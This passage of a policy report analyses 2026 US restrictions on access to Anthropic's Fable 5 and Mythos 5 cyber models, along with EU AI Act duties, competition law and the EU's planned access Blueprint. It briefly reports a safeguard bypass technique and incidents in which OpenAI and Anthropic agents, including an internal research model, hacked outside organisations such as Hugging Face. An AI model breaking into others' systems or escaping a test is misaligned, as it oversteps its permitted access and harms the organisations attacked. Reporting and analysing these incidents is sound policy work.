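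Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A court might have settled that question, but it has less reason to rule now that the directive has been withdrawn. Commerce may therefore be able to claim the same authority again without a judge having tested it.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested the Amazon technique on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration attack. If those tests are right, barring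 Europeans from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from China.

But the tests only partly address the government's worry. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so a better bypass might expose much more than the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a general bypass eventually. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had a stronger case than the one Anthropic rebutted.

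### Who lost access, and for how long?

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the exemption would cover more than 100 companies and institutions, all American. On 30 June, Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models in a further letter, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

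| Who | Time without Fable 5 | Time without Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General public, in the US and abroad | 19 days (12 June to 1 July) | Never had it |
| American organisations on the exemption list | 19 days | About 14 days (12 to 26 June) |
| Project Glasswing members outside the US | 19 days | More than 19 days; no public date for their return |
| ENISA | 19 days | Had only an offer in June; the Commission confirmed use on 10 September |

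Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a small number of partners in the three days before the directive, so some foreign members of Glasswing may have lost the prospect of access rather than access they already had. The same is true of the EU, which had only an offer from Anthropic.

The exemption of 26 June made access depend on the organisation's nationality rather than the person's. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while the French government could not. The original ban also covered allies' testers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but three days after the release the ban cut off the institute's foreign staff from the model. Chatham House argued that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

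After 30 June the law no longer required a licence, but the government still had influence over foreign Glasswing members' access because Anthropic was coordinating with it over which of them to readmit. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also noted that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again when it saw fit.

Anthropic made concessions to restore access to the models. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, so European users regained a slightly less useful model. The company also promised American agencies expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing capacity for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of talks ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.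 Press accounts of the talks mention only Anthropic and American officials, although allies also had interests in the outcome.

The European Commission reacted mildly. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that it looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Having a second supplier made the wait easier but gave the EU little protection against American restrictions, because OpenAI is also American. Regnier insisted that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in a planned technology dialogue with the United States. The previous week, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, so they were helping to supply the American industry while the American government restricted their access to that industry's best products.

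Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than have them imposed. Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that the directive undercut the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad and strengthened foreign ambitions for "AI sovereignty". A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that could win business from such a shift, said governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

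### From orders to requests

The government soon obtained a restricted release without using any known legal power. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had changed the plan at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that he had told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

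Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation. An Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), described them as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI may still have made the choice itself if it only shared a list, but not if it needed approval for each name.

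On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The request had therefore delayed general release by at least 12 days, while Anthropic spent 18 days under a formal order. The request did less damage than the order because OpenAI's customers were waiting for a new model, whereas Anthropic's had lost one they already used.

A week later, reports suggested that the government wanted to choose recipients routinely. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said companies would need explicit government approval for the partners they included in future rollouts. That would take the choice away from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. A source also said that a new government clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would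 put the White House in charge of which companies could use new models.

A White House official denied this and told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". All the sources, including the official, were anonymous, and no published document confirms either account. If CNBC's sources were right, the administration had gone well beyond its own order, which tells the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order separately leaves the selection of trusted partners to developers and the government together.

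Anthropic's expansion of its verification programme in October suggests that officials do not approve every recipient. The government may still have approved the programme as a whole, or asked for limits that neither side has disclosed.

### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had met its deadline. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that staff presented it to selected companies the next day but did not plan to publish it, and that attendees could not scan or photograph it. Even participating companies therefore had to rely largely on memory. Semafor reported that the White House gave no reason for the secrecy, though officials planned a public event to promote the framework.

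Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which spoke to people briefed at the meetings. They described these features:

- **Models:** The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models.
- **Security:** During the government's 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments. Only some employees could use them, with detailed logs of who did.
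- **Reviewers:** Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.
- **Timing:** Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release.

The framework applies to closed models, which allies such as European authorities need permission to access. Its preference for reviewing nearly finished models also matters to them, because a late review is more likely to delay everyone else's access than an early one, which could run while the provider was still working on the model.

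The largest gap for allies is the uncertainty over who counts as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify and whether any foreign government could. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The term also has several meanings. In the executive order, trusted partners are organisations that a developer and the government select together. In Lutnick's June letter they were companies exempt from a licence requirement, and in OpenAI's announcement they were its first customers. According to Chatham House, a trusted partners scheme for certain countries was discussed at the G7. An organisation that qualifies under one of these definitions may not qualify under another.

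The secrecy drew criticism from several political directions. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), a group of senators asked for a clear public framework to give "industry and allies confidence" in American technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the evaluation criteria, the companies covered or the partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which favours stronger AI rules, published a coalition letter urging release on 9 September.

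The government has reasonable grounds for keeping parts of such a framework secret. Publishing detailed cyber tests could help attackers, or help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons justify classified benchmarks, which the order provides for separately, but they don't explain why the government would withhold the eligibility rules for foreign partners or the procedure for choosing them.

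### Is this licensing in fact?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, made the fullest case that the administration now licenses frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. On his account, the government sets the standards for a model, influences who may have it early and decides when the public may have it, without a statute passed for the purpose. In Conner's view, the June directive made the "voluntary" framework compulsory in practice, because every developer could see what might happen if it refused a request.

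Conner mainly fears abuse. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access and not the other, and could do either in secret. Conner points to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. The argument also has some support from people with very different politics. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

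The administration responds that companies take part by choice and that the executive order disclaims licensing. Some evidence supports this. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic shut off its models. If so, fear of a similar directive cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in checking a risky model.

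The best test would be for a company to release a covered model without taking part. No known rule forbids this, but no company is publicly known to have done it. Legally, then, the administration is right, except for the 18 days when Anthropic needed a licence. In practice Conner has the stronger case, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to treat a request from the government as optional. Commerce has shown that it can stop a release within hours, and a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

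For an ally, an informal system may be worse than an open licensing law. A Dutch grid operator could check whether it qualified under a law's published criteria and help the provider to apply, whereas now it may not know whether the provider or the government turned it down. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Foreign users would have no right to object under his proposal, but they could at least learn from the published reasons why they had lost a model and what might restore their access.

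### What can providers share with foreign governments?

No public American rule appears to bar providers from giving foreign governments access to frontier models, but none guarantees that they may. The executive order does not address the question. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Fable and Mythos, but he did not renounce the legal theory behind it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the framework's unknowns on 13 October, more than ten weeks after the framework was completed. No later announcement appears to have settled the question by early December.

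Access became easier in practice during the autumn, although the published rules stayed the same. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first and opened it to other applicants about five weeks later. Anthropic may have chosen that order itself, agreed to a US government request or followed the secret framework. If it was Anthropic's choice, European authorities could try to negotiate a better order for the next model with the company. Otherwise they would have to negotiate with Washington.

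### China's draft controls

China is also preparing to restrict AI exports, so European organisations cannot avoid the problem simply by switching to Chinese providers. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

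China's draft, roughly like Commerce's old advisory opinions, treats handing over the technology as an export, but not letting a foreigner use it remotely. A European company could keep sending questions to a restricted model on servers in China, but the model's provider could not freely install it in the company's own data centre. Local installation often matters more for cyber defence, because a defender has to show the model the code to find flaws in private software, and a bank or ministry may be unwilling to send its code to China.

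Both governments treat published models more leniently. The American framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after their release, and the Chinese draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. An organisation that has downloaded a model's weights can also keep running them whatever either government later decides. Chinese open-weight models were quickly closing the gap with American ones by July, according to CNBC. They give allies a fallback that no provider can switch off, though they are probably weaker at finding flaws than the models allied governments spent the year trying to obtain.

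## Does any existing law give a right of access to a frontier model?

No law in the EU or the United States gives a hospital, a bank or a security firm a general right to use a frontier model. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it guarantees access only to the European Commission, which may examine a model to check its risks and its provider's compliance. Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to deal with a business it has turned away, though the legal test is hard to meet and cases take years. The US government has emergency powers to make companies supply goods and services, and it decides who benefits.

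### What providers owe under the AI Act

Article 53 sets the basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must prepare technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, so that those companies can understand what the model can do and meet their own legal duties. Providers may still protect their trade secrets.

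If a provider refuses a security firm access to its model, the firm might argue that the provider still owes it the documentation because it intends to build on the model. If the firm won, it would get the documentation but still not be able to use the model. A hospital that only wants to scan its own software usually has no claim to the documentation, because it isn't building an AI system.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce risks at EU level, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

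The Commission has three powers to enforce these duties. The mildest, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, is to demand the provider's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request that a provider meet its Article 53 duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

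The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access the Commission can ask for when it evaluates a model. This includes the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful, and can make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

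The Commission's powers are broad, but they don't help an applicant whom a provider has refused. Those that affect a model's availability reduce it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach. No article lets it order a provider to offer a model to anyone other than the Commission itself.

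Companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits complaints to breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act by providers that have placed the model on the EU market. None of those articles obliges a provider to accept a customer, so a firm cannot report a refusal of access as a breach.

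### Could the Commission stretch its powers to help defenders?

The most promising argument rests on the duty to reduce risk. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software of European power grids, and attackers will soon have a similar model. Letting grid operators use the model first would make an attack less likely to succeed. The Commission could evaluate the model, find a serious systemic risk and request that defenders get early access as a mitigation measure under Article 93. The article does not define "mitigation measures", so its wording does not rule this out.

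The provider could reasonably reply that the Act concerns risks that stem from its own model, and that it has already reduced those by keeping the model away from attackers. It could add that the remaining danger to the grid comes from other companies' models. A court might also doubt that a power to limit risk includes a power to choose the provider's customers. Nobody appears to have tried arguing for access under the Act.

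A negotiated duty to give access is more realistic. During talks with the AI Office, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation. A provider under pressure over cyber risks could include access for European infrastructure operators in its commitments. The Commission could then make that promise binding without any new law, but only if the provider offered it.

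Evaluation access is a poor substitute. Commission evaluators might find flaws in software that European institutions use by running a model on it. But the access has to suit the objectives of the evaluation, and months of routine scanning for banks and ministries would not. The Commission's outside experts must also keep sensitive information confidential. ENISA would be an awkward choice of expert because the Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months, and that would include ENISA's agreement with Anthropic.

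### How large could a fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine for refusing evaluation access at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so the ceiling for a fine in 2026 is:

0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

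Lawfare put Alphabet's maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to providers with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is more than €15 million. Lawfare also describes a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or evaluation access. The Act's text on general-purpose models contains no such tier and applies the 3% limit to refusal of access.

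The ceiling on the fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing provider's current income. The procedure is also slow. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days, so a dispute over one model could easily outlast that model's time at the frontier. A provider with a large European business still has good reason to cooperate early, because the Commission can fine it up to five years after the refusal.

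### When do the duties begin?

Most of these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. Compliance Kit's *Placing on the Market (EU AI Act)* explains that this happens when the provider first makes it available in the EU. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available" as supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The definitions set no minimum number of customers and do not mention a public launch.

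| How the provider uses or shares the model | Has it placed the model on the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Sells it to the public in the EU | Yes |
| Gives it to a few vetted companies in the EU, with free credits | Very probably, because the supply is commercial even without payment |
| Runs it behind its own security product, which it sells in the EU | Yes, because the Act counts a model inside the provider's own system |
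| Gives it only to partners outside the EU, for use there | Probably not |
| Uses it only inside the company | Disputed |

Project Glasswing shows that whether a model is on the EU market can depend heavily on who receives it. Mythos Preview was probably not yet on that market in April if the unnamed organisations admitted that month were American, like the named partners, and nobody used the model in Europe. But Microsoft and JPMorganChase have large European operations, so even the April launch may have placed it on the EU market. The case that it was on the market became clearer in June, when Anthropic admitted organisations in several member states.

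EU product law does not normally treat providing an unfinished product for testing as supply to the market, and a provider might argue that preview access falls under this rule. This argument would be hard to sustain for Mythos Preview, because partners used it to repair software that millions of people rely on and Anthropic had published a price for use beyond the free credits.

If a provider shares a model only outside the EU, the Act's duties for models generally do not apply, even when the model finds flaws in software that Europeans use. A separate rule covers AI *systems* abroad whose output people use in the EU, but it does not extend the duties for models in the same way. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that this rule could create an open-ended risk for foreign providers because they may be unable to control where an output ends up.

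This gives providers a reason to leave Europeans out of early releases. A company that does so may also keep the AI Office from evaluating the model, while one that admits a single European bank probably takes on all of the AI Act's duties. Anthropic accepted those duties when it expanded Glasswing, so they were evidently not prohibitive. Still, a stricter Act could make providers slower to include European partners.

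The Act is less clear about what happens before launch. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*. One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as requiring a provider to account for development risks once it launches the model. A broader reading would require the provider to manage those risks as they arise.

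*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its provider never releases it publicly. The question became urgent in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

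Some of the Act's provisions support Andrš. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Commission has a reasonable case if a provider's staff in Dublin or Paris use such a system, but a weaker one if the model stays in a laboratory in California.

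Providers have reasons to prefer the narrow reading. Experimental models change from week to week, so documents about them quickly go out of date. A duty to give regulators access to an unreleased model would also expose its trade secrets to more people and could delay the launch. For the Commission, however, evaluations are most useful before launch, when a warning can still change what the provider releases. Unless the broader reading prevails, the EU will often need providers' consent to use its planned evaluation capacity.

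### What has the Commission done with its powers?

Providers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* appeared soon after the Mythos announcement, before those powers took effect, so it was broadly right that no regulator had the authority to demand the model.

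The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen said that they had gone to some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. Others received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The requests covered:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models;
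- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that does not answer receives another request before it risks a fine.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case may settle whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. If the Commission and the courts decide that it does, the AI Office will have a stronger claim to examine models that no European customer has received.

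The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine by early December. Four months is a short time for either, and the AI Office may lack the staff for many evaluations. In May, Lawfare described the Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small and cited a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026), but this too would give access to inspectors rather than defenders.

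### What does signing the Code of Practice change?

Signing the July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, but the underlying duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a provider signs. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission says it will place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests for information, according to Lawfare. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Lawfare named Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

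The Code's rules on outside access concern evaluation. The European Commission's July action plan cites Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Measure 7.4, which requires them to pass any resulting reports to the AI Office. Exceptions apply, for example when a provider has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under Measure 3.5, providers should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and publish criteria for judging their applications.

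That last requirement is the closest the EU's rules come to a procedure for applying for access. A European security firm with good researchers could apply under it to study a model's dangers. The provider would still choose among the applicants, and the firm could not use the access to scan its customers' code.

The Code mostly helps the provider when someone seeks access to use a model. Measure 5.1 lists "staging the access to the model", which can include limiting access to vetted users, as an example of a safety measure. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, sees Anthropic's handling of Mythos as this kind of measure. A provider can therefore tell a refused applicant or a regulator that it was following the Code. Defenders can argue for access because the same measure mentions offering tools that others can use against a model's risks, but this too is only an example.

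The Code does not specify how many users a provider should admit or when it should admit more, so a provider could comply whether it admitted ten organisations or ten thousand. Just Security objects that the Act and its guidance also leave open how far companies must reduce a risk. Martino Lena finds a similar gap in the Code's disclosure rules, which identify the stages at which providers must explain themselves but let them decide which information is relevant.

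### Could a security firm sue under EU competition law?

EU competition law forbids a company to abuse a dominant market position. Refusing to supply another business can be an abuse, but courts start from the principle that companies may choose their customers. The main precedent is *Bronner*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1998. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court set three conditions for such a claim:

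- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant in its market.
- The refusal has no objective justification.
- The service is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner lost because he could sell his paper by post or through shops and kiosks, though less conveniently, and had not shown that a second delivery network was unrealistic.

The Court relaxed the test for some cases in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to make its software for car screens work with an app that helped drivers find charging points, made by the Italian company Enel X. The Court held that a service need not be indispensable if its owner developed it for other companies to use as well as for its own business. A refusal can then be an abuse if it is capable of harming competition, even if the company seeking access has stayed in the market. The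 owner can refuse if opening the platform would threaten its security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

A European firm that sells code-scanning services would be a fairly strong claimant if Anthropic refused it a Mythos model, because Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Security, that runs on Mythos. A hospital or a ministry would have a weaker case, however much it needed the model. It doesn't compete with Anthropic, so it would struggle to show that the refusal harmed competition.

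The firm would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant. EU courts generally presume dominance when a company keeps a market share above 50%, so much depends on how the market is defined. Anthropic has strong rivals among general-purpose models. In a market limited to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws, it may have had no rival for a few weeks in April, until OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5, but courts look for power that lasts longer than that.

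If the firm did prove dominance, it would have a good argument for the *Android Auto* test, because Anthropic's business is largely letting other companies build on its models, and the company gave Mythos to outside partners from the start. Anthropic could reply that it opened Mythos to a small group for a special purpose and never made it a general platform. The *Bronner* test would fit better if a provider had kept a model entirely to itself. As with the AI Act, sharing a model with a few partners may expose a provider to more legal duties than sharing it with nobody.

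The difference between the two tests would probably decide the case. Under *Bronner*, the firm would very likely lose, because OpenAI's models, Anthropic's public models and downloadable models are all imperfect substitutes, much as kiosks were for home delivery of newspapers. Under *Android Auto*, it would need to show only that the refusal could harm competition among security firms. It could point out that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of its largest competitors, joined Glasswing at the start. It could also complain of discrimination if Anthropic had admitted comparable firms on terms it denied to others.

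Anthropic would then argue that the danger of misuse justified its refusal. The Court's examples in *Android Auto* concerned the security of the platform, whereas Anthropic fears harm to the public. The firm seeking access could cite *Hilti* (1991), in which a maker of nail guns said it had excluded other companies' nails for safety reasons. The EU's lower court held that public authorities, not a dominant company, should police dangerous products. Anthropic's case would be stronger than Hilti's because it would be controlling its own product rather than acting against competitors' goods, and because the Code of Practice endorses staged access. A well-documented security reason would probably succeed, but it would be less convincing if the firm met every published condition and Anthropic had given similar companies access.

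Even a firm that wins its claim could get access too late. Enel X first approached Google in 2018, the Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021, and the Court ruled in 2025. Competition authorities can order temporary measures sooner, but they need evidence of urgent and serious damage to competition. For a security firm in 2026, a competition case would be useful mainly as a threat in negotiations or as a way to change a provider's policy for later models.

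### What can American law compel?

American antitrust law would help the same firm even less. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company sued Verizon for giving rivals poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and reaffirmed that companies, even monopolists, are generally free to choose whom they deal with. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms. The Court also noted that it had never recognised a duty to share "essential facilities", an idea some lower courts had used.

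The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a long-standing joint ticket with its only local rival, apparently giving up profit to weaken it. The exception is narrow, and the Court in *Trinko* placed the case at or near the outer limit of liability. A security firm that Anthropic had never given access to Mythos could not use this exception. A firm that had paid for Mythos for years and lost access when Anthropic launched a competing product would have an argument if the cut-off made no business sense apart from harming a rival. Anthropic could still cite security concerns in its defense.

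Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, the government decides who receives the supply. The president can make companies accept certain contracts and perform them before others, but only while the Act's powers are in force, and Congress must renew them periodically. The contracts must serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly to include protecting critical infrastructure and helping foreign nations with theirs. The president could therefore try to make a provider serve American hospitals, or even a European electricity grid.

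Such an order would be easier to defend if it required a provider to deliver a service it already sells. It is less clear that the Act can force a company to change a model or remove its limits. According to press reports, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act this way against Anthropic in February 2026, before it labelled the company a supply chain risk. An ally can ask Washington to use the Act on its behalf but cannot invoke it directly. A European grid operator, for example, would need American officials to decide that protecting its network served the national defence of the United States.

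## Can guidance without obligations change what providers do?

Guidance can help European organisations get access from a provider already willing to give it. On its own, it has little influence over an unwilling provider and none over a provider's home government that objects. The European Commission's Blueprint for structured access was due in the last quarter of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The best evidence about the Blueprint's prospects comes from the Commission's plan and from earlier voluntary arrangements, most of which concerned access for evaluation.

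### What the Commission wants the Blueprint to contain

The European Commission announced the Blueprint in its cybersecurity action plan of 7 July. In it, the Commission accepts that a provider may have good safety reasons to restrict a model with advanced cyber abilities. But it complains that providers often don't disclose which organisations qualify for access or how to apply, so European authorities and infrastructure operators may get a model too late to make good use of it.

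The Blueprint, which the Commission is preparing with ENISA, would set criteria for different types of organisation: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It would also explain how to identify organisations of each type. Governments have already done much of this work for infrastructure. The NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, from energy and health to food and postal services, and requires member states to list the organisations that fall under it. A provider could ask the Slovak authorities whether a water company is on their list instead of investigating the company. The lists may have gaps, because some member states were late to write NIS2 into national law.

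An organisation can be important enough for such a list without being able to keep a powerful hacking tool safe, so the Blueprint would also include security criteria. The plan gives no details, but ENISA's talks with Anthropic suggest that the criteria would have to cover how an organisation protects sensitive data and how much access a provider can have to its systems. If the criteria settled these questions in a standard way, the next agency wouldn't have to negotiate them again.

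Eligible organisations would get access through a common mechanism. The Commission has not explained who would run it or whether it would do more than forward applications. Forwarding alone would save applicants some searching. Providers would benefit far more from a public body that checked applicants and vouched for them, but that body would need expert staff and would share the blame if an organisation it had approved misused the model.

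Providers would use the same mechanism to tell the EU about planned trusted access programmes, and organisations with access to the same model would use it to share what they had learned. Advance notice would have helped in 2026, when Anthropic's American partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it.

The Blueprint should also prepare the EU for losing access, whether a provider or a foreign government withdraws the model. The Commission has not listed the measures. Sensible ones might include keeping a second supplier under contract and testing open models as a fallback. The action plan already urges organisations to look for flaws with open-source models. This part of the Blueprint would be useful even if every provider ignored the rest. The Commission will separately explore joint purchasing.

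Providers could lawfully ignore the Blueprint, which the Commission says "will not introduce new obligations for providers". The action plan as a whole proposes no new legislation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. In its list of key actions, the Commission promises a Blueprint "to ensure that European organisations can access such capabilities safely and timely", but a document without legal force cannot ensure that access.

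The deadline in the same list was the fourth quarter of 2026. Techzine reported on 10 September that the Commission and ENISA were still working on the Blueprint, and they had apparently not published a final text by 5 December. The final version may differ from the plan, which mostly describes what the Blueprint "should" contain.

### Why might a provider follow it anyway?

The most practical reason is that vetting applicants costs money. If 1,000 European operators each apply to three providers, and every provider checks every applicant, the providers carry out 3,000 checks. If one European body checks each applicant once and all three providers accept the result, 1,000 checks are enough. Providers would probably repeat some of the work, because they would still face the consequences if an applicant misused the model. But even if they repeated half of their 3,000 checks, the total would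 fall to 2,500, including the European body's 1,000.

Small operators stand to gain most when somebody other than the provider checks applicants. Checking a regional hospital may take a provider nearly as long as checking a national bank, but admitting the hospital protects fewer people, and the hospital spends less. A provider with limited staff therefore has good reason to leave the hospital until last, as Anthropic in effect did when it chose partners by how many people an attack on them could affect. If the checking has already been done, admitting the hospital takes the provider much less work.

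Following the Blueprint may also help a provider show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission wants the document to identify safety measures, such as staged access, that complement the ones providers must take against systemic risks. A provider that admitted Europeans on the Blueprint's terms could cite this when the AI Office asked how it manages cyber risks. But staged access can already count as a safety measure when it includes no Europeans. To change providers' choices, the Commission would have to treat a scheme as a better safety measure if it includes European defenders. That would be reasonable, since attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders have repaired everywhere, but it would come close to creating the obligation the Commission has promised not to create.

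Published criteria would also make refusals harder to explain. At present, a rejected applicant may never learn why it was turned down. If it could show that it met the Blueprint's criteria, the provider would need a specific reason to refuse. This pressure only works if somebody hears about the refusal, but the plan does not require providers to report refusals, and an applicant that hopes to gain access later may prefer not to complain. A provider might also have a reason it cannot give, such as a confidential request from its own government.

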